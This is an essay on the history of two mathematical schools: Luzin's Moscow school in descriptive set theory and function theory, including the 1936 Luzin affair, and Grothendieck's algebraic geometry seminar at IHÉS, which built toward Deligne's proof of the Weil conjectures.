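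Luzin gave his pupils methods as well as problems. In an account quoted by Lorentz (2002) in *Mathematics and Politics in the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1953*, Luzin said that he often invented the method of solution for a pupil, insisted that the pupil publish the result under his own name, and sometimes used the same method later in his own work, which produced a "very strong interlacing" of ideas. This was generous, but it made it hard to tell afterwards whose ideas were whose.

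### Suslin finds Lebesgue's mistake

The school's most famous discovery concerns Borel sets. One can build these from intervals by taking everything outside a set already built and by combining a numbered list of sets, possibly infinite, into one. Both operations can be repeated any number of times. The rational numbers form a Borel set, and so do the irrationals. In 1915 mathematicians believed that every set they would meet in practice was a Borel set.

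Luzin had tried and failed to resolve Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of points on the line is either countable, meaning that its points can be put in an endless list, or has as many points as the whole line. In the summer of 1915 Aleksandrov proved this for Borel sets. If mathematicians needed only Borel sets, his proof practically settled Cantor's question.

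Lebesgue had claimed that projecting a Borel set in the plane vertically onto a line always gives another Borel set. The projection of a union is the union of the projections, but Lebesgue also assumed that for a sequence of sets, each inside the one before, the projection of their intersection is the intersection of their projections. This fails for the half-planes above height 1, above height 2, above height 3 and so on. Each projects onto the whole line, but no point lies in all of them, so the projection of their intersection is empty.

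Mikhail Suslin, a student from a peasant family in Saratov province, noticed Lebesgue's mistake and told Luzin. The Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński was present. He was interned in Russia as a subject of Austria-Hungary, and Egorov and a colleague had obtained permission for him to live in Moscow. In an account that Demidov quotes, Sierpiński recalled that Luzin took the student's claim very seriously, confirmed that Lebesgue was wrong, and then helped Suslin and guided his work.

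A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, so Suslin needed a Borel set whose projection is not Borel. Mathematicians now call the projections of Borel sets analytic sets. The usual modern argument assigns each analytic set on the line a number as its code, so that the pairs (code, member) form an analytic set in the plane. Let $D$ be the set of numbers that belong to the set they encode. $D$ is analytic. If its complement were analytic too, it would have a code $c$, and $c$ would belong to the complement exactly when it belonged to $D$, which is impossible. The complement of a Borel set is Borel and therefore analytic, so $D$ is not Borel.

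Suslin's note, published in 1917 in the *Comptes Rendus* of the Paris Academy, also contained the theorem that a set is Borel exactly when both it and its complement are analytic. Analytic sets also have a definite length, and the uncountable ones have as many points as the line. The continuum hypothesis was again an open problem for more complicated sets. The school now had a new subject to itself, descriptive set theory, which studies sets according to how complicated their definitions are.

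Suslin had published, in France, a correction to the work of Henri Lebesgue, a leading French mathematician of the time. Luzin's pupils could publish in Paris because France was Russia's ally in the First World War, and the people best able to judge their work read it there. The Italian geometers had no comparable readers for their disputed proofs in the 1930s.

### Trigonometric series

Luzin's thesis posed problems about trigonometric series, infinite sums of waves such as $a_n \cos nx + b_n \sin nx$. Cantor had shown that if such a series adds up to zero at every point, all its coefficients are zero. Mathematicians expected the same to hold if the sum was zero everywhere except on a set of points that can be covered by intervals of arbitrarily small total length. In 1916 Menshov constructed a series with non-zero coefficients that adds up to zero everywhere outside such a set. Adding it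 to any other series gives a different series with the same sum outside that set.

The Fourier series of a function is the trigonometric series obtained by measuring how much of each wave the function contains. Luzin conjectured that this series converges to the function almost everywhere if the square of the function has a finite integral. In 1922 his pupil Kolmogorov, aged 19, followed Luzin's rule of looking for counterexamples and found an integrable function whose Fourier series diverges almost everywhere. This was the best early result on the question, but it did not refute the conjecture, because the square of Kolmogorov's function has no finite integral. Lorentz reports that everybody then took the example for a first step towards a refutation. The question was still important half a century after Luzin posed it, when the Swedish mathematician Lennart Carleson proved the conjecture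 in 1966. Together the two results show almost exactly where convergence stops.

### The questions nobody could answer

In 1924 and 1925 Luzin extended Suslin's idea by taking the complement of an analytic set in the plane, projecting it, taking the complement of the result, projecting again, and so on. Each round produces sets that earlier rounds could not. Luzin called them all projective sets and asked whether they share the good properties of analytic sets, in particular whether an uncountable complement of an analytic set always has as many points as the line, and whether every projective set has a definite length.

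Luzin soon suspected that no one would ever find out whether every projective set has a well-defined length. In his first note on these sets, in 1925, he wrote that the answer "is not known and never will be known". At a congress in Moscow in 1927 he argued that old problems in number theory are also hard but have many connections to other parts of mathematics, while the problems about sets were simple to state and completely isolated. There were only a few combinations of elementary reasoning to try, and if none of them worked, he thought, one should worry about the foundations. In his book on analytic sets, published in Paris in 1930, he called the question of length unsolvable, arguing that the ways of defining projective sets and the definition of length have no logical bearing on each other.

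Kurt Gödel's work from the end of the 1930s supplied half of the answer about length. He described a model of the standard axioms of set theory in which the real numbers can be ordered so that each has only countably many before it, and the order is simple enough to be a projective set. In this model, the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in the unit square for which $x$ comes before $y$ has no area. Each horizontal slice contains only countably many points and has length 0, so the area would have to be 0, but each vertical slice contains all but countably many points and has length 1, so the area would also have to be 1. The set lies only one step beyond the complements of analytic sets.

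The American logician Robert Solovay proved the other half in 1970. Assuming that the axioms remain consistent when one adds a certain very large infinite number, he built a model in which every projective set has a definite length. The standard axioms therefore cannot decide whether every projective set has one. They also cannot decide whether every uncountable complement has as many points as the line. In Gödel's model every uncountable set does, but the method that Paul Cohen introduced in 1963 gives models in which some uncountable complements have fewer.

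Neretin thinks Luzin was apparently the first to understand that the unsolved problems of set theory were unsolvable. Let $\aleph_0$ be the size of a countable set and $\aleph_1$ the next infinite size, so that the line has $2^{\aleph_0}$ points and the continuum hypothesis is $2^{\aleph_0} = \aleph_1$. In 1935 Luzin proposed a "second continuum hypothesis", $2^{\aleph_0} = 2^{\aleph_1}$, and said that it seemed to him as free from contradiction as the first. The two cannot both be true, because $2^{\aleph_1}$ is always larger than $\aleph_1$, so he was in effect claiming that the axioms permit either, which supports Neretin's view.

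Luzin could not prove any of this, because the methods came from mathematical logic, in which he did not work. He also rejected the idea that mathematicians could simply choose an answer. In the 1927 talk he said that the size of the line is a single reality, which "must be on the alephic scale where it is", even if people can never find the place. In the 1930 book he wrote that if the problems stayed unsolved, mathematicians would have to reform their idea of the line itself.

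### What the wall did to the pupils

In Morrell's account, a research school needs problems that an ordinary student can finish in order to flourish. Until about 1922 Luzin could supply them, because the new theory was full of questions that were easy to state and fairly easy to answer. But no student, however able, can finish an undecidable problem or find out why he failed. After his success with Borel sets, Aleksandrov tried to prove the continuum hypothesis for all sets, which is undecidable. He failed and left Moscow to stage plays in the provinces.

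When Lev Shnirelman was a first-year student, probably in 1921, Luzin told him to drop his lectures, study nothing and think only about the continuum hypothesis, and he lost a year, according to Lev Pontryagin, who heard the story from Shnirelman. Pontryagin disliked Luzin, and Neretin points out that Luzin was working hard on the problem himself and had not yet concluded that it was hopeless. Even so, this was poor advice for a beginner.

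A smaller group, including Novikov, Lyudmila Keldysh and Aleksei Lyapunov, stayed with the subject or joined it later. Keldysh recalled that they worked with great enthusiasm to solve the problems that set theory could solve and identify those it could not. By her account they did this over fifteen years, although at the time they could only guess which problems were unsolvable. Later work supports her. The logician Vladimir Uspensky wrote in the 1980s that hardly anyone had found a solvable problem among the serious ones that Luzin and Novikov discussed and left open. The remaining pupils had gone about as far as the axioms allowed, which was a real achievement, but to outsiders the field appeared inactive.

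### Topology and probability

The first departures came before the undecidable problems and so had other causes. Under Egorov's influence, Pavel Urysohn turned from analysis to topology, the study of properties that survive continuous stretching and bending. Aleksandrov joined him in this work, and dated the start of their friendship to the night of 30–31 March 1921, which they spent walking around Moscow. Urysohn developed a theory of dimension that applies to very irregular spaces. In the summers of 1923 and 1924 the two travelled abroad and met David Hilbert, Emmy Noether, Felix Hausdorff and L. E. J. Brouwer, so they no longer needed Luzin for introductions. Urysohn died while swimming off the coast of Brittany on 17 August 1924, and Aleksandrov went on to build the Moscow school of topology.

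Luzin took his students' departures badly. At the 1936 hearings, Aleksandrov said Luzin had told him in 1922 that there could be "no scientific contact" between them while Aleksandrov worked on topology. By 1936 Aleksandrov was trying to ruin Luzin, so the exact words are doubtful. Lyusternik later wrote that the departures hurt Luzin, and Pontryagin wrote that they made him jealous, but both men had also joined the attack on him.

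The move to probability was a shorter step, because the pupils kept using Luzin's methods. If a number between 0 and 1 is chosen at random and written in binary, its digits behave like tosses of a fair coin, so a statement that holds for almost every number is also a statement about chance. For almost every number, half of the digits are 1s in the long run. In 1924 Khinchin found how far the count of 1s deviates from half. Among the first $n$ digits, for large $n$, the deviation repeatedly comes close to $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \log\log n}$ but does not exceed it by any fixed percentage. Khinchin and Kolmogorov published a joint paper on random series in 1925. In 1933 Kolmogorov published the modern axioms of probability, in which the probability of an event is the size of a set of outcomes, in the sense that Luzin's pupils had learned from Lebesgue's theory.

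Others left for differential equations, number theory and fluid dynamics. In a poem about the school, Lyusternik said that he first drifted away when he began to wonder whether the pupils themselves had inflated Luzin's fame. By 1923 he was approximating the solutions of differential equations on a grid, which was not one of Luzin's topics.

### The decay of the 1920s

Neretin dates the decay of the group to 1922–1930 and considers it natural and good for mathematics, although the quarrels were unusually bitter. Suslin had been the first to leave. Luzin had found him a post at a new polytechnic in Ivanovo, where part of the group went during the civil war to escape hunger in Moscow. Suslin quarrelled with the rector, did not take his examinations, resigned, and died of typhus in 1919.

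Nina Bari, who stayed loyal to Luzin all her life, gave the most useful account of the group's difficulties in a biography of him she drafted in 1950. Luzin had four or five close pupils in 1914 and dozens of people working in his direction by 1922. A group of that size, many of them now mature mathematicians with views of their own, needed an administrator, and she admitted that he had very little talent for administration. From 1925 to 1930 he also spent much of his time abroad, including most of the last two years in Paris, working on his book on analytic sets.

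Lavrentiev dated the collapse to 1925–1928 and attributed it to a shortage of accessible problems, since those had been solved and everyone had been stuck on the rest for years. He and Bari were describing different stages. Personal ambition and new interests led Aleksandrov and Urysohn to leave while Luzin's subject was still productive. The shortage of accessible problems better explains why so few gifted newcomers replaced them.

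The Moscow institute where Luzin worked voted not to support his election to the Academy of Sciences. Khinchin called this vote the first crack between Luzin and the university. The Academy elected him anyway in 1929, but to its philosophy section, which annoyed him. In 1930 the police arrested Egorov, who died in exile the following year, and Luzin gave up his university post for one at an institute of aerodynamics.

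### July 1936

In March 1935 the Academy confirmed Luzin as head of its mathematical group, which in practice made him the chief mathematician of the Soviet Union. He also chaired the commission that awarded degrees. He was bad at this kind of work, and most Moscow mathematicians objected.

Smithies, in *The 1936 Luzin affair*, traces the attack on Luzin day by day from the surviving record. On 27 June 1936 Luzin published an article in the newspaper *Izvestiya* praising the standard of mathematics at a school he had visited. On 2 July a writer in *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, accused him of hypocritical praise that harmed the school. The next day an anonymous writer in *Pravda* called him an enemy in a Soviet mask. The charges were that he praised weak work, published his best papers abroad and his second-rate ones at home, stole results from Suslin and Novikov, kept young talent out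 of the Academy, and held reactionary views. The Academy set up a commission, which met five times between 7 and 15 July. Aleksandrov, Khinchin, Lyusternik and Shnirelman, all former pupils, spoke against him. Kolmogorov came to one session and said little. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein and the naval engineer Aleksei Krylov defended him.

At the third session the commission voted for a resolution that Luzin's recent activity had harmed Soviet science and the Soviet Union. Lorentz judges that this wording would have handed the case to the secret police. Two days later the chairman, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, an old Bolshevik with access to Stalin, brought instructions to use academic language and drop the legally dangerous phrase. The commission finally declared Luzin's conduct unworthy of a Soviet scientist and gave him a warning. He remained an academician but lost his administrative power.

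The charge of plagiarism was the one closest to mathematics, and the accusers could not prove it. Novikov and Lavrentiev, the two living pupils whose work Luzin was accused of stealing, had grievances against him but refused to join the attack. Suslin had thanked Luzin in print for the idea behind his results, but Aleksandrov claimed that Luzin had forced Suslin to write this. Luzin was also attacked for flattering Lebesgue by crediting him with Luzin's own ideas. In the preface to Luzin's 1930 book, Lebesgue had joked that Luzin was happy only when he could credit his ideas to someone else. Aleksandrov answered that Luzin did this to conceal that he was stealing from his pupils.

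### A revolt or a persecution

Neretin offers one of two competing explanations of the affair, that it was a revolt inside the profession. In his account, Aleksandrov wanted Luzin out of the Academy and started the attack, though he did not write the *Pravda* article, and the accusations that he and Kolmogorov made were about scientific ethics. The best evidence is a letter to Sierpiński from June 1935, a year before the articles, in which Luzin wrote that Aleksandrov dreamed of replacing him by proving that all his ideas came from Suslin. A family recollection by Novikov's son, that Aleksandrov had sent a list of Luzin's misdeeds to a well-connected Party member in Saratov, is hearsay and much weaker evidence.

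The other explanation became common after 1989, when the historian Adolf Yushkevich described the affair as a lesson Stalin gave the intelligentsia. The editors of the published record developed it, arguing that the ideologist Ernst Kolman started the affair with the editor of *Pravda*. Kolman had attacked Luzin in 1931 and ran the science department of the Party's Moscow committee. Smithies accepts that Kolman almost certainly wrote the anonymous article.

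In another version of the same notes, Neretin argues against this in detail. Smithies reports, for instance, that Kolman's denunciation kept Luzin from the international congress in Zurich in 1932, but the Politburo had approved the trip on 25 August. According to a colleague's account, which Kolmogorov passed on in a letter that October, Party officials told Luzin on 31 August to go and on 3 September offered to send him by aeroplane, and each time he replied that it was too late. Luzin does not seem to have been an outcast after 1936 either. His textbook came out again in 1937 and 1938, he kept his seat on the editorial board of the main mathematical journal, and in 1945 the state decorated him.

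The secret police already had a political case against Luzin. In 1933 they had forced his friend Pavel Florensky, a priest and mathematician, to confess to belonging to an invented party that planned to make Luzin foreign minister. They never used this case, though the leadership could have destroyed Luzin with it in 1936 without a dispute about who discovered analytic sets.

Still, Neretin's reading understates the danger. Scientists elsewhere who felt that an old professor had stolen their ideas could write a hostile review or vote against him. In Moscow, Luzin's accusers could use *Pravda* and charge him with serving fascist science, and only Stalin's advice removed the dangerous sentence. Kutateladze, in *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia*, blames both the Party and the pupils, and holds that scientists themselves did most to create Stalinism in science. His view seems fairest to the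 evidence, because the motive and most of the accusers came from within the profession, though it was the state that made the quarrel a threat to Luzin's life.

Kutateladze also suggests that the pupils' hatred came partly from a mathematical need to escape Luzin's search for one true foundation. The letters and minutes do not show this. They are about credit, elections and insults, and the quarrel continued over the same things. In 1946 Luzin voted against Aleksandrov's election to the Academy, and Kolmogorov slapped Luzin in the face.

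### A school that succeeded by ending

The school ran out of solvable problems in descriptive set theory within about twenty years of Suslin's discovery, but it was very successful at training mathematicians. Demidov calls the dispersal of its students a chain reaction and treats it as the foundation of Soviet mathematics. Aleksandrov taught Pontryagin, and Khinchin helped to teach the number theorist Aleksandr Gelfond. By the early 1930s, Luzin's students and their own students worked in most areas of mathematics, while his seminar had shrunk to a few people.

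Luzin does not deserve all the credit for the school's success. Egorov chose and prepared the first pupils and sent Urysohn towards topology. Petrograd, as St Petersburg was then called, produced a brilliant generation in the same years without a seminar like Luzin's, so part of the explanation is that Russia had many gifted students. But according to Lorentz, who studied there, Petrograd's leading professor, Vladimir Steklov, could not offer them problems as new and exciting as Luzin's. Within a decade or so, Moscow dominated mathematics in the country.

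The pupils could also leave Luzin and still find work. The Soviet state wanted mathematicians for engineering and its new technical institutes, and the Party largely let them choose their own topics. Many pure mathematicians had a second post in applied work, which Neretin thinks made them less dependent on the heads of their own subject. Severi's juniors had no such alternative. A pupil who disagreed with Luzin about which problems were worth solving could work on others and see whether he was right.

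Novikov worked longest on the original questions. In the early 1940s he turned to mathematical logic, which had the tools to address them. In 1951, a year after Luzin's death, he published a proof that the axioms are not enough to show that every projection of the complement of an analytic set has a definite length, much as Luzin had said in 1925.

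## Grothendieck's seminar near Paris, 1960–1970

Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014) led the school that gave algebraic geometry its present language. It met at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHÉS), a small institute that Léon Motchane founded in 1958 and that soon settled at Bures-sur-Yvette, south-west of Paris. Grothendieck chose most of the school's problems and coined many of its terms, but the main aim of his programme was to prove a set of conjectures that André Weil had published in 1949. He announced the programme at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Edinburgh in August 1958.

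### Weil's conjectures

The conjectures concern the number of solutions that equations have in finite number systems. One such system consists of the remainders on division by 5, namely 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, because one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them, except by 0. One can solve $y^2 = x^3 - x$ there by trying each $x$. When $x$ is 0, 1 or 4, the right-hand side is 0, so $y$ is 0. When $x$ is 2, it is 6, which leaves remainder 1, so $y$ is 1 or 4. When $x$ is 3, it is 24, which leaves remainder 4, so $y$ is 2 or 3. That makes seven solutions. Geometers add one point at infinity, so the curve has 8 points.

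There is also a system with 25 elements, the numbers $a + b\sqrt{2}$ with $a$ and $b$ taken from the five remainders, and more generally one with $5^n$ elements for every $n$. Counting by hand soon becomes hopeless, but a single formula gives every answer:

$$N_n = 5^n + 1 - \alpha^n - \beta^n, \qquad \alpha = -1 + 2i,\quad \beta = -1 - 2i.$$

For $n = 1$ this gives $5 + 1 + 2 = 8$ points. For the system with 25 elements it gives 32, and for 125 elements, 104.

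The complex solutions of the same equation form the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops, and the formula contains two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both with absolute value $\sqrt{5}$. Weil conjectured that something similar holds for equations in any number of unknowns, if they define a smooth shape. A finite list of numbers like $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should give all the counts. The list should have a symmetry, which in the example pairs $\alpha$ with $\beta = 5/\alpha$. If the starting system has $q$ elements, a number that belongs to a hole of dimension $i$ should have absolute value $q^{i/2}$.

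The conjecture about absolute values limits how irregular the counts can be. On a curve of genus $g$, for example, the number of points differs from $q + 1$ by at most $2g\sqrt{q}$. Weil had proved all the conjectures for curves, but for surfaces and higher-dimensional varieties he had only examples and an analogy.

### Schemes and étale cohomology

The analogy was with Solomon Lefschetz's formula from the 1920s, which counts the fixed points of a map from an ordinary space to itself, meaning the points the map leaves in place. The map acts on the holes of each dimension. Each action can be written as a matrix, and the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is called the trace. Adding the traces with alternating signs gives the number of fixed points. On $y^2 = x^3 - x$ the right map raises both coordinates to the fifth power. Only the five remainders equal their own fifth powers, so the fixed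 points are the 8 points already counted. The traces are 1 in dimension 0, $\alpha + \beta = -2$ in dimension 1 and 5 in dimension 2, and $1 - (-2) + 5 = 8$.

To turn this into a proof, someone had to define a hole in a geometry where no point is near another. Topologists record holes using cohomology, an algebraic tool that relies on arbitrarily small neighbourhoods. Algebraic geometers usually form neighbourhoods by removing from a shape the points where some further equation holds. On a curve, these neighbourhoods are so large that any two overlap, and they cannot detect a loop.

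Grothendieck's étale cohomology treats certain coverings as if they were small neighbourhoods. For example, the map $z \mapsto z^2$ wraps the complex plane, with the point 0 removed, twice around itself, and the two sheets never meet. The whole plane has no such covering, so the covering reveals the missing point. Because the map is given by a formula, it also makes sense in other number systems. In the biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant* (2004), Jackson explains that *étale* describes the sea at slack tide, when its surface looks like a sheet.

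Grothendieck was confident of the idea from 1958, when he heard Jean-Pierre Serre lecture on a related construction. In a conversation recorded in *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School*, Grothendieck's former student Luc Illusie suggested that this was because, once the method gave the right answer for curves, one could slice a larger shape into curves and work upwards.

Grothendieck built this theory on schemes. Weil's generation usually restricted the number systems they would allow, and Grothendieck thought it ridiculous to do so from the start. A scheme can begin from any commutative ring, a system with addition and multiplication in which the order of multiplying does not matter. The whole numbers form one such ring, and their scheme has a point for each prime. So $y^2 = x^3 - x$ becomes a family of curves, with one for every prime and one over the rational numbers. Geometers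 can then compare the doughnut of complex solutions with the count of 8. A ring may also contain a nonzero element $t$ with $t^2 = 0$, which gave Enriques's infinitely close curves the meaning they had lacked.

Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné began to write this up as the *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* (EGA). The 1960 plan had thirteen chapters, ending with "Weil cohomology", but only four appeared. Much of the rest went into the seminar, whose volumes are called SGA (*Séminaire de géométrie algébrique*).

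### Tuesdays at Bures

The seminar began in 1960. When Illusie joined in 1964, it met on Tuesdays at a quarter past two, lasted an hour and a half and ended with tea. Grothendieck gave most of the talks. He usually wrote preliminary notes over the summer, gave them to potential speakers, divided the lectures among his students and asked them to write up the text.

Illusie knew no algebraic geometry when he first came to Grothendieck with a question about something else. Grothendieck told him that his approach was not leading anywhere, gave a long speech that Illusie barely followed, and asked him to write up the first lecture of the autumn. Illusie wrote about fifty pages, which was a normal length. When another member, Christian Houzel, offered ten pages, Grothendieck told him to come back when he had fifty.

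Before that write-up, Illusie had also given Grothendieck a paper of his own that he thought was finished. Grothendieck returned it covered in pencilled notes, and everything had to change, including the French. He then invited Illusie to his house to go through the corrections, and they worked from two in the afternoon until half past eleven at night, stopping for a walk or tea and for dinner with the family. Illusie found the remarks nearly always right and was glad of them. Not everyone welcomed such corrections. John Coates took notes on Grothendieck's lectures about the standard conjectures, on which Grothendieck hoped to base the proof of Weil's last conjecture, but gave up when the notes came back covered in corrections. Steven Kleiman eventually wrote up the lectures.

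Grothendieck insisted that every assertion, even a trivial one, have a proof or a reference, and he hated phrases such as "it's easy to see". According to Jackson, he let students be vague, but any precise details they gave had to be true, and he did not accept "almost true". Like Enriques, he explained mathematics to students on walks, but Grothendieck's reasons ended up in print. This made the published texts long. Spencer Bloch complained to Illusie about the endless numbered back-references in EGA, which might lead to something deep or to something obvious.

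Writing everything out also exposed mistakes. In the seminar of 1965–66 Grothendieck explained that when an object is built from two pieces, the trace of a map on the whole is the sum of the traces on the pieces. This is true for ordinary vector spaces, and nobody in the room saw a problem with extending it to derived categories, the more flexible setting the school used. Grothendieck then asked Daniel Ferrand to write up a related construction. Ferrand got stuck, went back to the simpler statement about traces, and found a counterexample to it. Pierre Deligne, a young Belgian who had attended since 1965, repaired the theory by keeping a more precise record of how the pieces fit together, and Illusie extended the repair in his thesis.

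Ferrand belonged to the group, so this was an internal check. But Serre, John Tate, Claude Chevalley and other established mathematicians also came on Tuesdays, and none of them depended on Grothendieck for their careers. The best outside check was the seminar's target, the Weil conjectures, which anyone who could count solutions to equations could understand, whatever they thought of schemes.

### Dividing up the programme

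*Theses directed by A. Grothendieck* lists thirteen. Ten of them cover the programme of the 1960s fairly systematically.

| Part of the programme | Theses |
|---|---|
| Algebra for computing cohomology | Jean-Louis Verdier on derived categories; Jean-Pierre Jouanolou on their use in étale cohomology; Jean Giraud on non-abelian cohomology |
| Relating a shape to its slices | Michèle Raynaud on Lefschetz's theorems |
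| Cohomology for the prime $p$ itself, where the étale theory fails | Pierre Berthelot on crystalline cohomology |
| Groups that vary in families | Michel Demazure on reductive groups; Michel Raynaud on ample sheaves |
| Small deformations | Luc Illusie on the cotangent complex |
| Schemes over more general spaces | Monique Hakim |
| The algebra intended for motives | Neantro Saavedra Rivano on Tannakian categories |

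Several of Grothendieck's students struggled with their assigned topics or disliked them. Illusie's first topic was a general formula for the cohomology of a product. He soon got stuck because the formula needed tools that did not yet exist, and in 2007 he doubted that the literature contained a good general version. Lucile Bégueri-Poitou got a topic on finiteness conditions that Illusie called hard and thankless, and she stopped working with Grothendieck. Illusie thought Michel Raynaud disliked the problem he was given. Raynaud found another himself, which impressed Grothendieck. Hakim finished, but was not happy with her topic and went on to quite different mathematics.

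Vladimir Drinfeld, who took part in the conversation, said such topics were bad for most students. Illusie agreed that they were good for Grothendieck. When Grothendieck did not know how to solve a problem he cared about, he left it to a student.

Grothendieck's problems were often too hard for Morrell's ordinary student, but the French system gave students years to work on them. The *thèse d'État*, the higher doctorate, could take seven or eight years, and Illusie held a salaried post at the national research agency, the CNRS, from 1963. In late 1967, after four years there, he still had nothing for his thesis. Then Grothendieck asked him about deformations, meaning whether one can continue a small change in a shape or a map, the question Enriques had got wrong in 1904. Illusie had the main results within a few months. He sent a sketch to Daniel Quillen, who had independently found the same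 object, and Quillen replied that it was fine.

Students also went beyond their instructions. When Illusie and Berthelot ran most of the 1966–67 seminar, Illusie reworked Grothendieck's notes in a more general setting, and Berthelot proved a result that Grothendieck had wanted but could not prove. Grothendieck praised Berthelot as "still more functorized" than himself.

Grothendieck's pupils had absorbed his taste. He disliked attacking a stated problem directly, and in a well-known passage he compared this to opening a nut with a hammer and chisel when one could soak the shell until it opened by itself. He thought nobody should try to prove anything that was not already almost obvious. He hardly used examples, whereas Castelnuovo and Enriques had worked mostly from them. According to one story, when somebody proposed that they consider a specific prime number, he suggested 57, which is 3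 times 19. Nicholas Katz, a younger colleague, told Jackson that Grothendieck's approach leads to sterile generalities "in less gifted hands", but that Grothendieck somehow knew which general things to think about.

### The last conjecture

Bernard Dwork, an American outside the school, proved in 1959 that a finite list of numbers gives all the counts. He did this without a new cohomology theory, using $p$-adic numbers, in which two whole numbers are close if a high power of $p$ divides their difference. Grothendieck's more general proof came in 1964 and used Lefschetz's formula in étale cohomology, as he had planned. He also proved the symmetry, so only the claim about absolute values remained unproved.

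For a curve, Weil had used an inequality that goes back to Castelnuovo and Severi. Let the curve have genus $g$ and $N$ points over a system with $q$ elements, and let $t = q + 1 - N$. Applied to the surface whose points are pairs of points on the curve, the inequality implies that for all whole numbers $r$ and $s$

$$g r^2 + t\,rs + g q\,s^2 \ge 0.$$

This holds for every $r$ and $s$ only if $t^2 \le 4g^2 q$, so $|t| \le 2g\sqrt{q}$. In the example above, $g = 1$, $t = -2$ and $q = 5$, so the expression is $(r - s)^2 + 4s^2$, which is never negative.

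Grothendieck wanted the same argument to work in every dimension. For this he needed the standard conjectures, which Enrico Bombieri formulated independently at about the same time. According to one group of them, certain operations on cohomology come from algebraic cycles, which are combinations of subshapes defined by equations. Another is a positivity statement that extends the inequality for curves. If true, the standard conjectures would imply all of Weil's conjectures.

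They would also support his theory of motives. Étale cohomology is many theories, one for each prime other than $p$, and they keep producing the same numbers. Grothendieck proposed that a single object, the motive, underlies all of them and splits algebraically into pieces. The curve $y^2 = x^3 - x$ has three pieces, which contribute 1, 2 and 5 to its 8 points. A line has 6 points over the same five remainders, and its two pieces contribute 1 and 5.

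Deligne proved the last conjecture in 1973, presented the proof that summer at a conference in Cambridge, and published it in 1974. He used étale cohomology and a method of slicing a variety into a family, which he and Katz had lectured on in the seminar of 1967–69. Grothendieck, who could not follow Lefschetz's arguments, had asked Deligne to explain Lefschetz's results there. To obtain positivity, Deligne used number theory instead of algebraic cycles. In 1939 Robert Rankin had estimated the coefficients of modular forms, a classical kind of function, by studying the series made from their squares, whose terms cannot cancel because squares cannot be negative. Deligne adapted this method to high even powers of the slices' contributions.

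The estimate he got was slightly too weak. For a variety of even dimension $d$, it showed that a number $\alpha$ belonging to a hole of dimension $d$ satisfies $|\alpha| \le q^{d/2 + 1/2}$. But one can apply the estimate to $k$ copies of the variety multiplied together. The product has dimension $kd$, and $\alpha^k$ is one of its numbers, so

$$|\alpha|^k \le q^{kd/2 + 1/2}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad |\alpha| \le q^{d/2 + 1/(2k)}.$$

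Since $k$ can be as large as one likes, $|\alpha| \le q^{d/2}$. By the symmetry, $q^d/\alpha$ is also one of the numbers and satisfies the same bound, so $|\alpha|$ is exactly $q^{d/2}$.

Deligne's proof of the last Weil conjecture used most of what the school had built, but not the final step Grothendieck had planned. It also drew on a paper by Rankin that Grothendieck did not know, and Tate called this more classical ingredient Grothendieck's "blind spot". Illusie found it strange in retrospect that the people at Bures had ignored modular and automorphic forms in the 1960s, when the subject was flourishing elsewhere.

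In July 1973 Katz and William Messing spent an evening explaining the new ideas to Grothendieck. He was excited, but disappointed that the proof left the standard conjectures open. Deligne told Jackson that Grothendieck did not care about the proof because it used a trick. Enriques and Severi had reacted to Poincaré's proof in much the same way, but their colleagues still followed their standards, whereas by 1973 very few people followed Grothendieck's.

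### Leaving Bures

In late 1969 the IHÉS professors objected to the institute's French military funding, which in some years reached about 5 per cent of its budget. Motchane agreed to stop taking it but accepted another army grant a few months later. Grothendieck resigned in a letter dated 25 May 1970. He pressed his colleagues to follow him, but none did, including Deligne, who had become a permanent professor largely on his recommendation. Deligne recalled that Grothendieck was surprised their closeness in mathematics did not extend further.

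The grant can be only part of the explanation. Illusie thought mathematics had grown less central to Grothendieck's interests since May 1968. David Ruelle, a physicist at the institute, compared Grothendieck's project to a building perhaps ten levels high. He said Grothendieck had worked on the lowest levels twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for ten years, and that at some age it becomes clear that one will not finish. In June 1970 Grothendieck told a crowded hall at Orsay that mathematical research was harmful, given the threats to humanity. Some students handed out flyers urging the audience to become "a little scheme remote-controlled by Grothendieck".

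Grothendieck founded a group called Survivre to campaign against militarism and environmental damage, and lectured for two years at the Collège de France. In 1973 he moved to the university at Montpellier, where he stayed until retiring in 1988. The students there were weaker, and although he supervised several doctorates, including one by Yves Ladegaillerie on topology, no school formed. A working group never got going. His 1980–81 seminar had one member, Jean Malgoire, and produced a 1,300-page manuscript. Grothendieck had always learned mathematics by talking and seldom by reading, so he suffered more from the lack of colleagues than most mathematicians would.

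### The charge of burial

Between 1983 and 1986 Grothendieck wrote *Récoltes et semailles* ("Reapings and Sowings"), part memoir and part indictment, and sent either the introductory volumes or the whole work to about two hundred colleagues. More than a thousand pages are about what he called the Burial. He accused former students, above all Deligne, of using his ideas without credit and of letting his work and his style die. He named six areas he thought they should have developed after 1970.

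Serre replied to the complaint about credit that everybody knew who had invented motives and the new cohomology, so people often did not bother to say so, and nobody attributed them to anyone else. This concedes part of the complaint, since a younger reader who meets an idea without a name attached will not know whose it was, but it does not amount to the deliberate plan that Grothendieck alleged. During the 1970s Deligne was his most frequent visitor from the Paris days and his main source of news. Jackson grants that credit was sometimes not given and that research moved away from Grothendieck's style, but thinks this falls far short of showing that his work was buried.

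Grothendieck's complaint that his work was neglected is less convincing. In a letter of February 1986, Serre asked him the question he expected from every reader: "why did you abandon the work in question?" Illusie called the idea that anyone had buried Grothendieck "completely ridiculous", because everybody in algebraic and arithmetic geometry uses his language and theorems. Illusie is one of the accused, but his claim is easy to check in any textbook on the subject. He also tried to argue the matter out with Grothendieck. They settled the factual points, but Grothendieck remained convinced that everyone was against him. The book circulated in photocopies until a French publisher issued it in 2022.

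Grothendieck thought motives were one of the areas that had been abandoned. He had published very little on them himself. He once asked to give six or seven lectures on motives at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, but the organisers thought that was too many. According to Deligne, the obstacle to progress was that nobody could construct enough algebraic cycles. Grothendieck had tried very hard and failed, and as of 2004 everyone else had too.

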